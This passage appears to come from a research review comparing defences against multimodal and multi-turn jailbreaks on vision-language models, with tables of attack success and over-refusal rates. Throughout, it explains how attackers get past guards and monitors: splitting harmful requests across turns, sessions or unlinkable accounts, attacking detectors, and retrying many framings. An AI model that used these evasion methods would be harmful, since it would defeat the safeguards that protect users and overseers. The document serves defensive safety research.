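| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 74.3 | 74.0 |

The defence worked best on all four models and hardly affected utility, though it outperformed AdaShield by at most one percentage point on the two larger Qwen models. The utility benchmarks do not focus on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where over-refusal is most likely.

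The full defence lowered the success rate of the attack with harmful examples on Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.7% to 25.6%. Refusals alone lowered it to 46.8% and benign examples alone to 34.9%, so the benign examples accounted for most of the reduction. ECSO lowered the rate to 31.3% and AdaShield to 36.4%, although AdaShield did better than ECSO on FigStep.

The detector is a weak point. When the attacker also altered the input to lower the detector's score, the attack succeeded on up to 46.8% of requests despite the full defence. A more robust detector reduced this to 40.8%.

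### TERM: adjusting the model's activations

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, describe a defence from November that acts while the model is writing. It works on text models and monitors attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. If $p_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and there are $K$ tokens, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i.$$

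It is near 0 when attention is concentrated on a few tokens and near 1 when it is spread evenly.

TERM measures the average entropy in one layer of the model as it reads the prompt, and uses this as a baseline. At each step of the answer, it measures the entropy again over the most recent tokens. It subtracts the baseline and a small margin, adjusts for the usual size of the differences, and converts the result into a signal $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1. A running total then determines how strongly TERM intervenes:

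$$C_t = \rho\,C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\, 1 - \beta C_t).$$

Each layer adds an update to the model's internal state. TERM multiplies the chosen layer's update for the most recent tokens by $\omega_t$. A value near 1 leaves the update almost unchanged, a smaller positive value weakens it, and a negative value reverses it. The model then generates an ordinary answer or refusal from the modified state.

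In their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Dang and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 9. If the first signal is 0.2, then $C_1 = 0.1$ and $\omega_1 = 0.1$, so the layer contributes a tenth of its usual update. A second signal of 0.2 gives $C_2 = 0.15$ and $\omega_2 = -0.35$, which reverses the update at about a third of its usual size. A first signal of 0.45 would reverse the update at about its full size.

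TERM needs no training or guard model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. However, it needs access to the model's internal activity, and someone must use labelled harmful and benign prompts to choose a suitable layer for each model.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven single-prompt text attacks and two sets of harmless requests that can trigger refusals. The table gives averages for five of the models they used.

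| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TERM | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 31.6% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 7.4% |

The first three results are excellent, but the benefit almost disappeared on Qwen3-8B, and over-refusal more than doubled on Qwen3-14B. On Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 15.85% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded, but 8.62% that had previously failed now succeeded.

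It is also unclear how well attention entropy indicates harm. Dang and colleagues chose the layer by comparing harmful requests with school mathematics problems, and attention entropy separated the two almost perfectly in the best layers. It separated harmful requests from ordinary harmless instructions less well, and in some layers no better than chance. Dang and colleagues do not treat it as a label of harmfulness. TERM still depends on reversal, without which it blocked only 41.7% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 38.1% for the undefended model.

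### Which attack fragments each defence can observe

The defences differ in how much of a divided request they can take into account.

| Defence | What it examines | What it changes | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaShield | The protected model checks the picture and text | The prompt | Nothing |
| ECSO | The model's answer | The picture, if the answer seems harmful | Nothing |
| DefenSee | The current picture and text | The prompt, by adding descriptions | Nothing |
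| Benign examples | The current request and any examples supplied with it | The context before the request | A detector and its thresholds |
| TERM | Attention while the model writes | One layer's updates | Nothing |

The three-turn attack by Das and colleagues includes the same picture in every message, so DefenSee could read the caption together with the final question. If the user sent the picture only in the first turn, a version of DefenSee that examined each message separately would miss the connection between the picture and the final question.

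Decomposition is harder to detect. DefenSee and ECSO would probably find nothing to act on in the bakery customer's separate questions about allergens, sugar and oven temperature, or in the answers. A model protected by AdaShield has the earlier conversation in its context, but AdaShield's instruction directs it to the current picture and text. A new instruction could ask the model to consider what the questions have in common, but that would be a different defence and need its own test.

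TERM might respond to the whole conversation, because the model can attend to earlier turns. But TERM takes its baseline from the prompt, which would include the attacker's earlier messages. If those messages had already made attention more diffuse, the baseline would rise and the later difference from it would shrink. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work, as do Wang and colleagues for DefenSee. Zhang and colleagues ran a multi-turn version of their attack, but not against their defence.

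### MAPA against defended models

*Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* tests two defences against MAPA, a multi-turn attack that chooses between text and images at each turn. The test used three models, protected by either AdaShield-Static or Llama Guard 3 Vision, a trained guard model from Meta.

| Protected model | No defence | AdaShield-Static | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
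|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 58.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 91.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Average | 96.7% | 69.4% | 75.0% |

The paper compares the defended averages with an undefended average of 88.9% and reports reductions of 19.5 and 13.9 percentage points. But the 88.9% comes from a sample of 30 requests, and the defended rates cannot come from a sample of that size. One of them, 78.33%, would mean 23.5 successes out of 30, but it matches 47 out of 60. The table therefore uses MAPA's undefended results on 60 requests, which give reductions of 27.2 and 21.7 points.

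On either comparison, MAPA still succeeded on more than two thirds of requests. AdaShield prevented about 28% of MAPA's successes, compared with 41% to 46% of FigStep's in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The models and judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that protection against single-message attacks does not fully carry over to adaptive conversations.

One likely reason is that each MAPA message reveals less of the harmful goal. Another is that MAPA can keep trying. Without a defence, it sent an average of 16 to 34 queries per request, depending on the model. A defence that let through only 7% of harmful queries would still let through at least one of 17 about 71% of the time, if the outcomes were independent. Giving a single-message attack the same number of queries would help separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of repeated attempts.

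The paper's main text does not specify whether the defences examined the whole conversation or only the latest message. If Llama Guard received one message at a time, for example, its result would be weak evidence of how well it recognises a complete attack.

A sample of 30 requests can show that an attack often works, but it is too small to measure the success rate precisely. Each request counts for 3.3 percentage points, and a measured rate of 86.7% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 70% to 95%. The sample has only five requests from each of six categories of harm, so it also cannot show which kinds of harm a defence misses.

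Sixty requests are too few to rank the two defences reliably. AdaShield's better average comes entirely from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it stopped 12 more attacks than Llama Guard. The two did equally well on LLaVA, and Llama Guard stopped two more attacks on Llama-3.2. But the sample is large enough to show that neither defence reliably protects against MAPA. Even in AdaShield's best result, 58.3% of attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 46% to 70%.

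## What the defences cost and where they fail

MAPA often succeeded against defended models. Besides stopping attacks, a defence has to be fast and cheap enough to run on every conversation, and it must not refuse too many harmless requests.

### Calls, delay and access

The table compares the main defences. Extra calls are calls to any model beyond the protected model's normal answer. The last column combines results from different sets of harmless requests, so it is not a ranking of the defences.

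| Defence | Extra calls | What the user waits for | What it observes | Access needed | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaShield-Static | None | Nothing extra | Current picture and text | Prompt | 19.0% to 30.3% |
| ECSO | 1, or 3 if the answer seems harmful | The whole answer and a check | The answer | Prompt and answer | 3.2% to 3.9% |
| DefenSee | Image tools and GPT-4o | Descriptions of the picture | Current picture and text | Prompt | 12.2% to 13.8% |
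| Benign examples | 1 detector | The detector's score | Current request and its examples | Prompt | Tested on ordinary tasks only |
| TERM | None | Small calculations at each token | Attention inside the model | Internal activity | 0.6% to 7.4% |
| FragGuard | 3 per 400 tokens of answer | The whole answer and its scores | The answer | Answer | Never measured (one question tried) |
| THRD | 2 or 3 per turn | Up to 15 to 22 seconds of checks | Messages, history and answers | Prompt and answer | 12.4% and 18.8%, single prompts only |
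| Sequential monitor | 1 per message | A check of the conversation so far | The conversation | Conversation | Threshold set for at most 10% |
| TurnGate | 1 per turn | The whole draft and a check | Conversation and draft answer | Draft answer | 16.6% of conversations |
| LLaVAShield | 1 per check | Depends on when it runs | Images, text and answers | Conversation | 0% in its own test, about 35% in another |

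TurnGate and LLaVAShield are trained guard models, and the defence with benign examples uses a trained detector. The other defences train nothing.

Only THRD has a detailed breakdown of its delay. On one consumer graphics card, Ma and colleagues measured 15.2 seconds of checks per turn with Qwen2.5-7B and 22.2 seconds with Llama-3-8B. The module that reads the conversation history took 63% of that time on Qwen and 78% on Llama. SAGE, which does not use the history, took 5.4 seconds on Qwen and 8.3 seconds on Llama.

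THRD uses its judgements of the history and the latest answer only from the next turn onward, so a system could make them while the user reads that answer. Only scoring the new message, which took 3.3 to 3.7 seconds, would then delay the next answer. Ma and colleagues suggest shortening the history or merging two of the modules.

Das and colleagues do not report FragGuard's delay. Longer answers require more calls, but each call processes only one fragment. If the scoring instructions take 300 tokens, the three defender models would process 21,000 tokens to score a 4,000-token answer in fragments, compared with 12,900 if each scored the whole answer once, because the instructions are repeated for every fragment. The reasoning that o1 does before each score adds more computation.

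Monitors that reread the conversation become more expensive as it grows. If a conversation has $n$ turns of $\ell$ tokens each, a filter that reads every turn once processes $n\ell$ tokens, whereas a monitor that rereads everything at each turn processes

$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + n\ell = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,\ell.$$

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 105,000 tokens over 20 turns of 500 tokens, instead of the 10,000 it would process by reading each turn once. According to Pramod and colleagues, asking a monitor to reason step by step also makes its output ten to a hundred times longer. Using a small model as the monitor can offset some of this extra computation. In their tests on decomposed requests, monitors that reread the conversation still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 with a 2-billion-parameter model.

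*Defensive M2S* (2026) compresses multi-turn conversations so that guard models take less computation to train. Nobody has to generate the assistant's answers for the compressed examples, which saves computation, but a guard trained only on such examples may be worse at judging answers.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Later fragments cannot lower FragGuard's maximum score, so the defender models could score each fragment as soon as it is complete and stop the protected model at the first high score. FragGuard would still refuse the same answers, but it can approve an answer only after scoring the last fragment.

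Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second and scoring takes two seconds. A 1,200-token answer has three fragments, which are complete after 8, 16 and 24 seconds. The system can stop after 10 seconds if the first fragment is harmful, but it can't release a harmless answer until 26 seconds, no sooner than if it had scored all the fragments together at the end. Showing each fragment as soon as it passes would let the user start reading after 10 seconds, but if the third fragment turned out to be harmful, the user would already have the first two.

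A late disclaimer or explanation can change the verdict on earlier text, so releasing text early is reasonable only when each piece can be judged without what follows. TurnGate has a similar limitation, because an unfinished draft may already contain enough information to complete a harmful goal, but an answer can be judged safe to send only once the draft is finished.

AdaShield, DefenSee, TERM and THRD all act before or while the model writes, so none of them has to hold back the finished answer.

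### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate defence produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are malicious, and a defence detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and $0.02 \times 99{,}900 = 1{,}998$ false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is correct.

If $\pi$ is the share of malicious conversations, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

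$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. The tests of sequential monitors allowed a rate of up to 10%, which would mean up to 9,990 false alarms.

The consequences depend on what the defence does after an alarm. A defence that supplies a safety rule may only make the answer more cautious. THRD's permanent refusal would end the conversations of 1,998 harmless users. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, they would need about 175 hours, of which about eight would go to real attacks.

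A second check that uses more compute could examine only the flagged conversations, about 2% of the total. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 94 true and 100 false alarms would remain. In practice it would probably remove fewer false alarms, because models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because it depends on the share of harmful examples. Instead, they set a limit on false alarms among harmless conversations and measure detection within that limit.

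Dang and colleagues' comparison of TERM with AlphaSteer, which also changes a model's internal activity, has a similar problem. On Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer blocked 99.3% of attacks and refused 20.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while TERM blocked 89.2% and refused 5.2%. Dang and colleagues subtract the refusal rate from the block rate, which gives TERM the better score, 84.0 to 78.5. This counts a percentage point of each equally, but in the example above, one point of detection is a single conversation and one point of false alarms is 999 conversations. XSTest prompts resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see a lower refusal rate than on XSTest.

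### Caution and helpfulness in MTMCS-Bench

*MTMCS-Bench* uses the same scenes to test whether models answer harmful questions and whether they refuse harmless ones. One picture shows people near the edge of a cliff. The user asks what a person in a red jacket is doing, then who is standing closest to the edge. The user's last question is which part of the rock might give way in the harmful version, and what safety equipment hikers need there in the harmless one.

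In the escalation setting, the two versions of a conversation differ only in the last of three messages. In the context-switch setting, the user first either states a harmful aim or asks something harmless, then asks the same two follow-up questions in both versions. A good model should take the harmful aim into account when answering those questions, without treating other users who ask them as suspicious.

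GPT-5-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful conversations and for helpfulness in the harmless ones. Wrong or vague answers also lower the helpfulness score, so these scores are not refusal rates. In a separate multiple-choice test, the models had to choose which of four descriptions matched the user's intention. The last two columns of the table show how often they chose correctly in the escalation setting.

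| Model | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness | Harmful intent identified | Harmless intent identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 77.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 | 62.7% | 90.4% |
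| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 | 49.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 56.1% | 93.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.48 | 3.30 | 2.10 | 2.97 | 24.6% | 81.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed fewer harmful intentions than GPT-5.2 but misread more harmless ones. In the context-switch setting, the larger Qwen model was safer than the smaller one but much less helpful. This trade-off is avoidable, since GPT-5.2 had the highest helpfulness score of all 15 models tested in that setting and tied for the highest safety score. The judge model is from the same family as GPT-5.2 and could favour it, although human ratings broadly agreed with the judge's.

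The benchmark also tested five defences on Qwen3-VL-8B. Self-Exam is the answer check by Phute and colleagues. Defensive Prompt Patch and AdaShield both add a protective instruction. Immune uses a trained reward model to steer the answer, and the fifth defence prompts the model to reason step by step.

| Defence | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
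|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.62 |
| AdaShield-Adaptive | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.64 |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 3.74 | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.76 |

The two protective instructions improved safety most and hardly affected helpfulness. This is better than AdaShield's high over-refusal on single messages would suggest. Yet with AdaShield, the model identified only 51.3% of harmful intentions in the context-switch setting, compared with 76.2% without it. *MTMCS-Bench* interprets this as more conservative answering rather than better recognition. But greater caution alone should also have lowered helpfulness. Perhaps the added instruction interfered with the multiple-choice test.

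FragGuard and THRD were not among the five defences. The paired conversations would be a good test of both, because they would show whether each defence responds to the user's aim or only to the subject.

### LLaVAShield, a trained guard

LLaVAShield processes a whole conversation, including several images, and assesses the user's and the assistant's sides separately. For each side, it outputs whether the content is safe, any rules it breaks and why. Huang and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

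Its dataset contains 4,484 annotated dialogues. Huang and colleagues started with 348 malicious aims and used an attacker model to search for conversations that jailbroke GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which produced 756 harmful dialogues. They added 2,000 safe ones from an existing collection of ordinary conversations and created the other 1,728 by modifying dialogues. For example, they replaced some harmful answers with safe ones to train the guard not to rate the assistant's answers as harmful because of the user's aim.

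They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for about three hours on eight graphics cards and tested it on 330 dialogues. The table also includes VLGuard-Test, an outside benchmark of safe and unsafe image inputs. The table's last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Harmful user sides found | Harmful assistant sides found | VLGuard-Test: unsafe inputs flagged | VLGuard-Test: safe inputs flagged |
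|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 87.6% | 98.7% | About 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 64.3% | 76.8% | About 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 48.8% | 71.2% | About 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.6% | 17.1% | 48.1% | Under 1% |

On its own test set, LLaVAShield found far more harmful dialogues than the other models, and it wrongly flagged none of the 160 dialogues in which the user's side was safe. Its F1 scores were 95.7% for users and 92.2% for assistants. Before training, the same model found only one of the 170 dialogues in which the user's side was harmful, so the improvement came from the training.

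These results probably overstate the guard's accuracy in ordinary use. The attack dialogues came from an automatic search and most of the safe ones from a separate collection, so the guard may have partly learned to recognise differences in style. Several dialogues can also share one malicious aim, so although the test dialogues did not appear in training, similar ones with the same aim may have.

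The true false-alarm rate may also be higher than the measured 0%. With no errors among 160 safe cases, it could still be about 2%, the rate that produced 1,998 false alarms in the earlier example. On the assistant's side, LLaVAShield wrongly flagged 3 of 201 safe cases. There, 97.4% of its alarms were correct because 39% of the test cases were harmful. If 0.1% were harmful, the same error rates would make only about 6% of the alarms correct.

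On VLGuard-Test, LLaVAShield flagged about a third of the safe inputs. It caught more unsafe inputs than GPT-5-mini, but a service with few attackers would probably prefer GPT-5-mini's result.

LLaVAShield adapts well to different rules. Huang and colleagues took 50 harmful dialogues and removed the rules that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". LLaVAShield flagged none of them, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user side in 30% of them and the assistant side in 34%. LLaVAShield's training included very similar rule changes, which helps explain the result.

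When Huang and colleagues removed the images from the harmful dialogues in the dataset and asked the target model again, the number of turns with a harm score of at least 4 fell from 652 to 411. This comparison may exaggerate how much images help an attacker, because they had kept these dialogues after the attacks worked with images, and some answers would probably have scored lower on a second attempt even with the images.

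### The case for each approach

Developers can use a training-free defence as soon as its instructions are written, without first collecting attacks. They can respond to a new rule by editing a prompt, and replace the checking model when a better one appears. Most of these defences, though not TERM, work with closed commercial models.

Trained guards can also protect closed models. LLaVAShield needs only the conversation, and TurnGate needs the draft answer, so neither requires access to the protected model's weights. Training-free defences save data and training time compared with these guards, but they do not necessarily need less access.

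The argument for trained guards is strongest when a service has many users, because the cost of training is spread over more calls. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads a conversation once will also usually cost less to run than three large models that score every fragment of every answer. However, none of the studies compares the two approaches at equal cost.

Trained guards can also make thresholds easier to adjust. FragGuard's five-point scale allows few thresholds if the scores are whole numbers. If 5% of harmless conversations receive the highest possible score, no threshold that flags anything can have a false-alarm rate below 5%. Pramod and colleagues could not get one prompted monitor's false-alarm rate below 63% on conversations with prompt injection, where a tool's output contains hidden instructions. Averaging several scores gives finer steps but requires more output. A guard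 model can instead supply the probability of its "unsafe" verdict, which allows much finer adjustment.

A guard with finer thresholds can still give wrong verdicts. LLaVAShield's false alarms on VLGuard-Test and TurnGate's weak transfer from chemistry to cybersecurity show that a trained guard can be poorly calibrated for unfamiliar material. A service would need to test any defence, trained or training-free, on its own harmless conversations before choosing a threshold.

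### Attackers who learn

Most of the attacks so far adjust their messages but do not learn from one request to the next. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, from August 2026, trains the attacker. First, a language model reviews failed attacks and revises the attacker's general written strategy. Reinforcement learning then changes the attacker model's weights to make success more likely.

The attacker was trained only against GPT-4o. On MM-SafetyBench, it succeeded 82.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 79.3% against Google's newer Gemini-3-Pro-Preview (the abstract gives 78.9%). The untrained attacker succeeded 35.4% of the time against GPT-4o. Revising only the strategy raised this to 68.7%, and changing only the weights raised it to 63.2%.

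The next table shows attack success against GPT-4o with four defences. IDEATOR is an earlier attack that rewrites each request after a failure but carries nothing over to the next. VLMGuard-R1 rewrites the prompt, and the last two defences are trained guard models.

| Defence | Trained attacker | IDEATOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 61.9% |
| AdaShield | 52.7% | 48.0% |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 49.2% | 42.7% |
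| Llama Guard 4 | 54.2% | 41.1% |
| LlavaGuard | 64.2% | 49.6% |

Every defence helped, but about half or more of the attacks still succeeded, even though the attacker had never trained against these defences. An attacker who had would probably succeed more often, so these figures are best read as a minimum for a determined attacker.

Most of the defences in the comparison, including FragGuard and THRD, have not been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. The clearest exception is the defence that uses benign examples, which lost much of its benefit when Zhang and colleagues attacked its detector.

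*CounterSteer* (2026), which concerns prompt injection in text, shows that a defence can lower the success rate per attempt and still fail against an attacker who makes many attempts. An attacker who knew about the defences tried 24 framings of each of 18 attacks. Two published inference-time defences each lowered the success rate per attempt from 71% to about 60%, but at least one framing still worked for all 18 attacks against one defence and for 17 against the other. The paper's own defence lowered the rate per attempt to 30%, but at least one framing still worked for 13 attacks.

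### Requests divided between conversations

Session splitting defeats any defence that checks each conversation separately. If four attackers each ask the bakery's chatbot one question, and ordinary customers ask the same questions in the same words, the defence receives identical input from both groups and cannot treat them differently.

If such a defence wrongly interrupts a share $f$ of these ordinary conversations, the chance that it interrupts at least one of $k$ attack conversations is

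$$1 - (1-f)^k,$$

assuming independent errors. With $f = 2\%$ and four conversations, this is about 8%. The defence can catch more of these attacks only by interrupting more ordinary customers. A better model, a longer context or a more careful reading of images would not help, because the missing information is in the other conversations.

In their October 2026 benchmark, Pramod and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents. A coordinating agent can give each part of a harmful task to a different agent, so that none of those agents' records reveals the goal. A monitor that reads each record separately can then miss the goal, just as a filter that reads one message at a time can. They suggest monitoring the coordinating agent's own record, which contains all the parts. This works only if the defender can see that record, and an attacker who coordinates the work on a private computer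 leaves no such record with the service. Their experiments cover single conversations and do not measure how well monitoring across several records works.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes stateful defences, which store a user's past queries and answers and look for misuse across them. These defences need the user to keep the same account, but an attacker can switch accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies this case, in which the attacker uses a local model to divide the task and combine the answers, and sends the parts from identities that the service cannot connect. Each request looks acceptable on its own, and the attack succeeds once the identities together have received all the necessary answers.

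*FragBench* (2026) tests detectors on attacks spread over many sessions. It has 24 attack campaigns with 100 variations each, and each variation has about 11 harmless-looking parts on average. The detectors learn from records of events such as tool calls. If variations of the same campaign appear in both training and testing, the results measure how well the detectors recognise known campaigns, and new campaigns may be harder to detect.

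Linking conversations also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of conversations, independently of one another, and blocks a user after one alarm, about a third of harmless users would lose access within 20 conversations. A stateful defence would need to weigh the evidence over time rather than act on a single alarm. It would also have to store and examine users' past conversations, which Pramod and colleagues describe as a form of surveillance.

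### From GPT-4o and LLaVA to current models

Many of the measurements in this field come from GPT-4o and early versions of LLaVA, and how well they apply to newer models depends on the attack. The original MM-SafetyBench images succeeded on 10.1% of requests to GPT-4o and 3.7% of requests to Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, but the trained attacker did almost as well on Gemini as on GPT-4o. Success rates for fixed attacks on GPT-4o can therefore overstate the risk for newer models, while results for trained attackers seem to apply better.

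The same paper reports identical FigStep success rates for GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview in all 13 categories. This is probably a copying error, so the FigStep figures cannot be used to compare the two models.

In the search that Huang and colleagues used to build their dataset, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of aims with GPT-4o, 90.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51.7% with GPT-5-mini. Single-turn image attacks also work on newer models. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates 24.7 percentage points higher than FigStep's on GPT-5.6 and 27.3 points higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since FigStep's rate cannot be negative, the attack must have succeeded on at least about a quarter of requests to each model.

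Results on LLaVA are harder to apply. In *MTMCS-Bench*, LLaVA-1.6-7B identified 24.6% of harmful intentions in the escalation setting, about the same as random guessing among four options. AdaShield prompts the protected model to recognise danger, so it may work better with a model that understands the conversation. Results can also differ between studies of similar models. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which introduced ECSO, reports a 37.6% safety improvement for LLaVA-1.5-7B on pictures that combine a scene with drawn text. Wang and colleagues found that ECSO reduced the average attack success rate for a different LLaVA model by less than six percentage points.

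An external check becomes less valuable as the protected model improves. Suppose 80 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example would succeed without a defence. A check that detects 99% of attacks would prevent about 79 harmful answers and raise 1,998 false alarms. If a newer model resisted 90 of the attacks by itself, the same check would prevent only about ten harmful answers and raise just as many false alarms.
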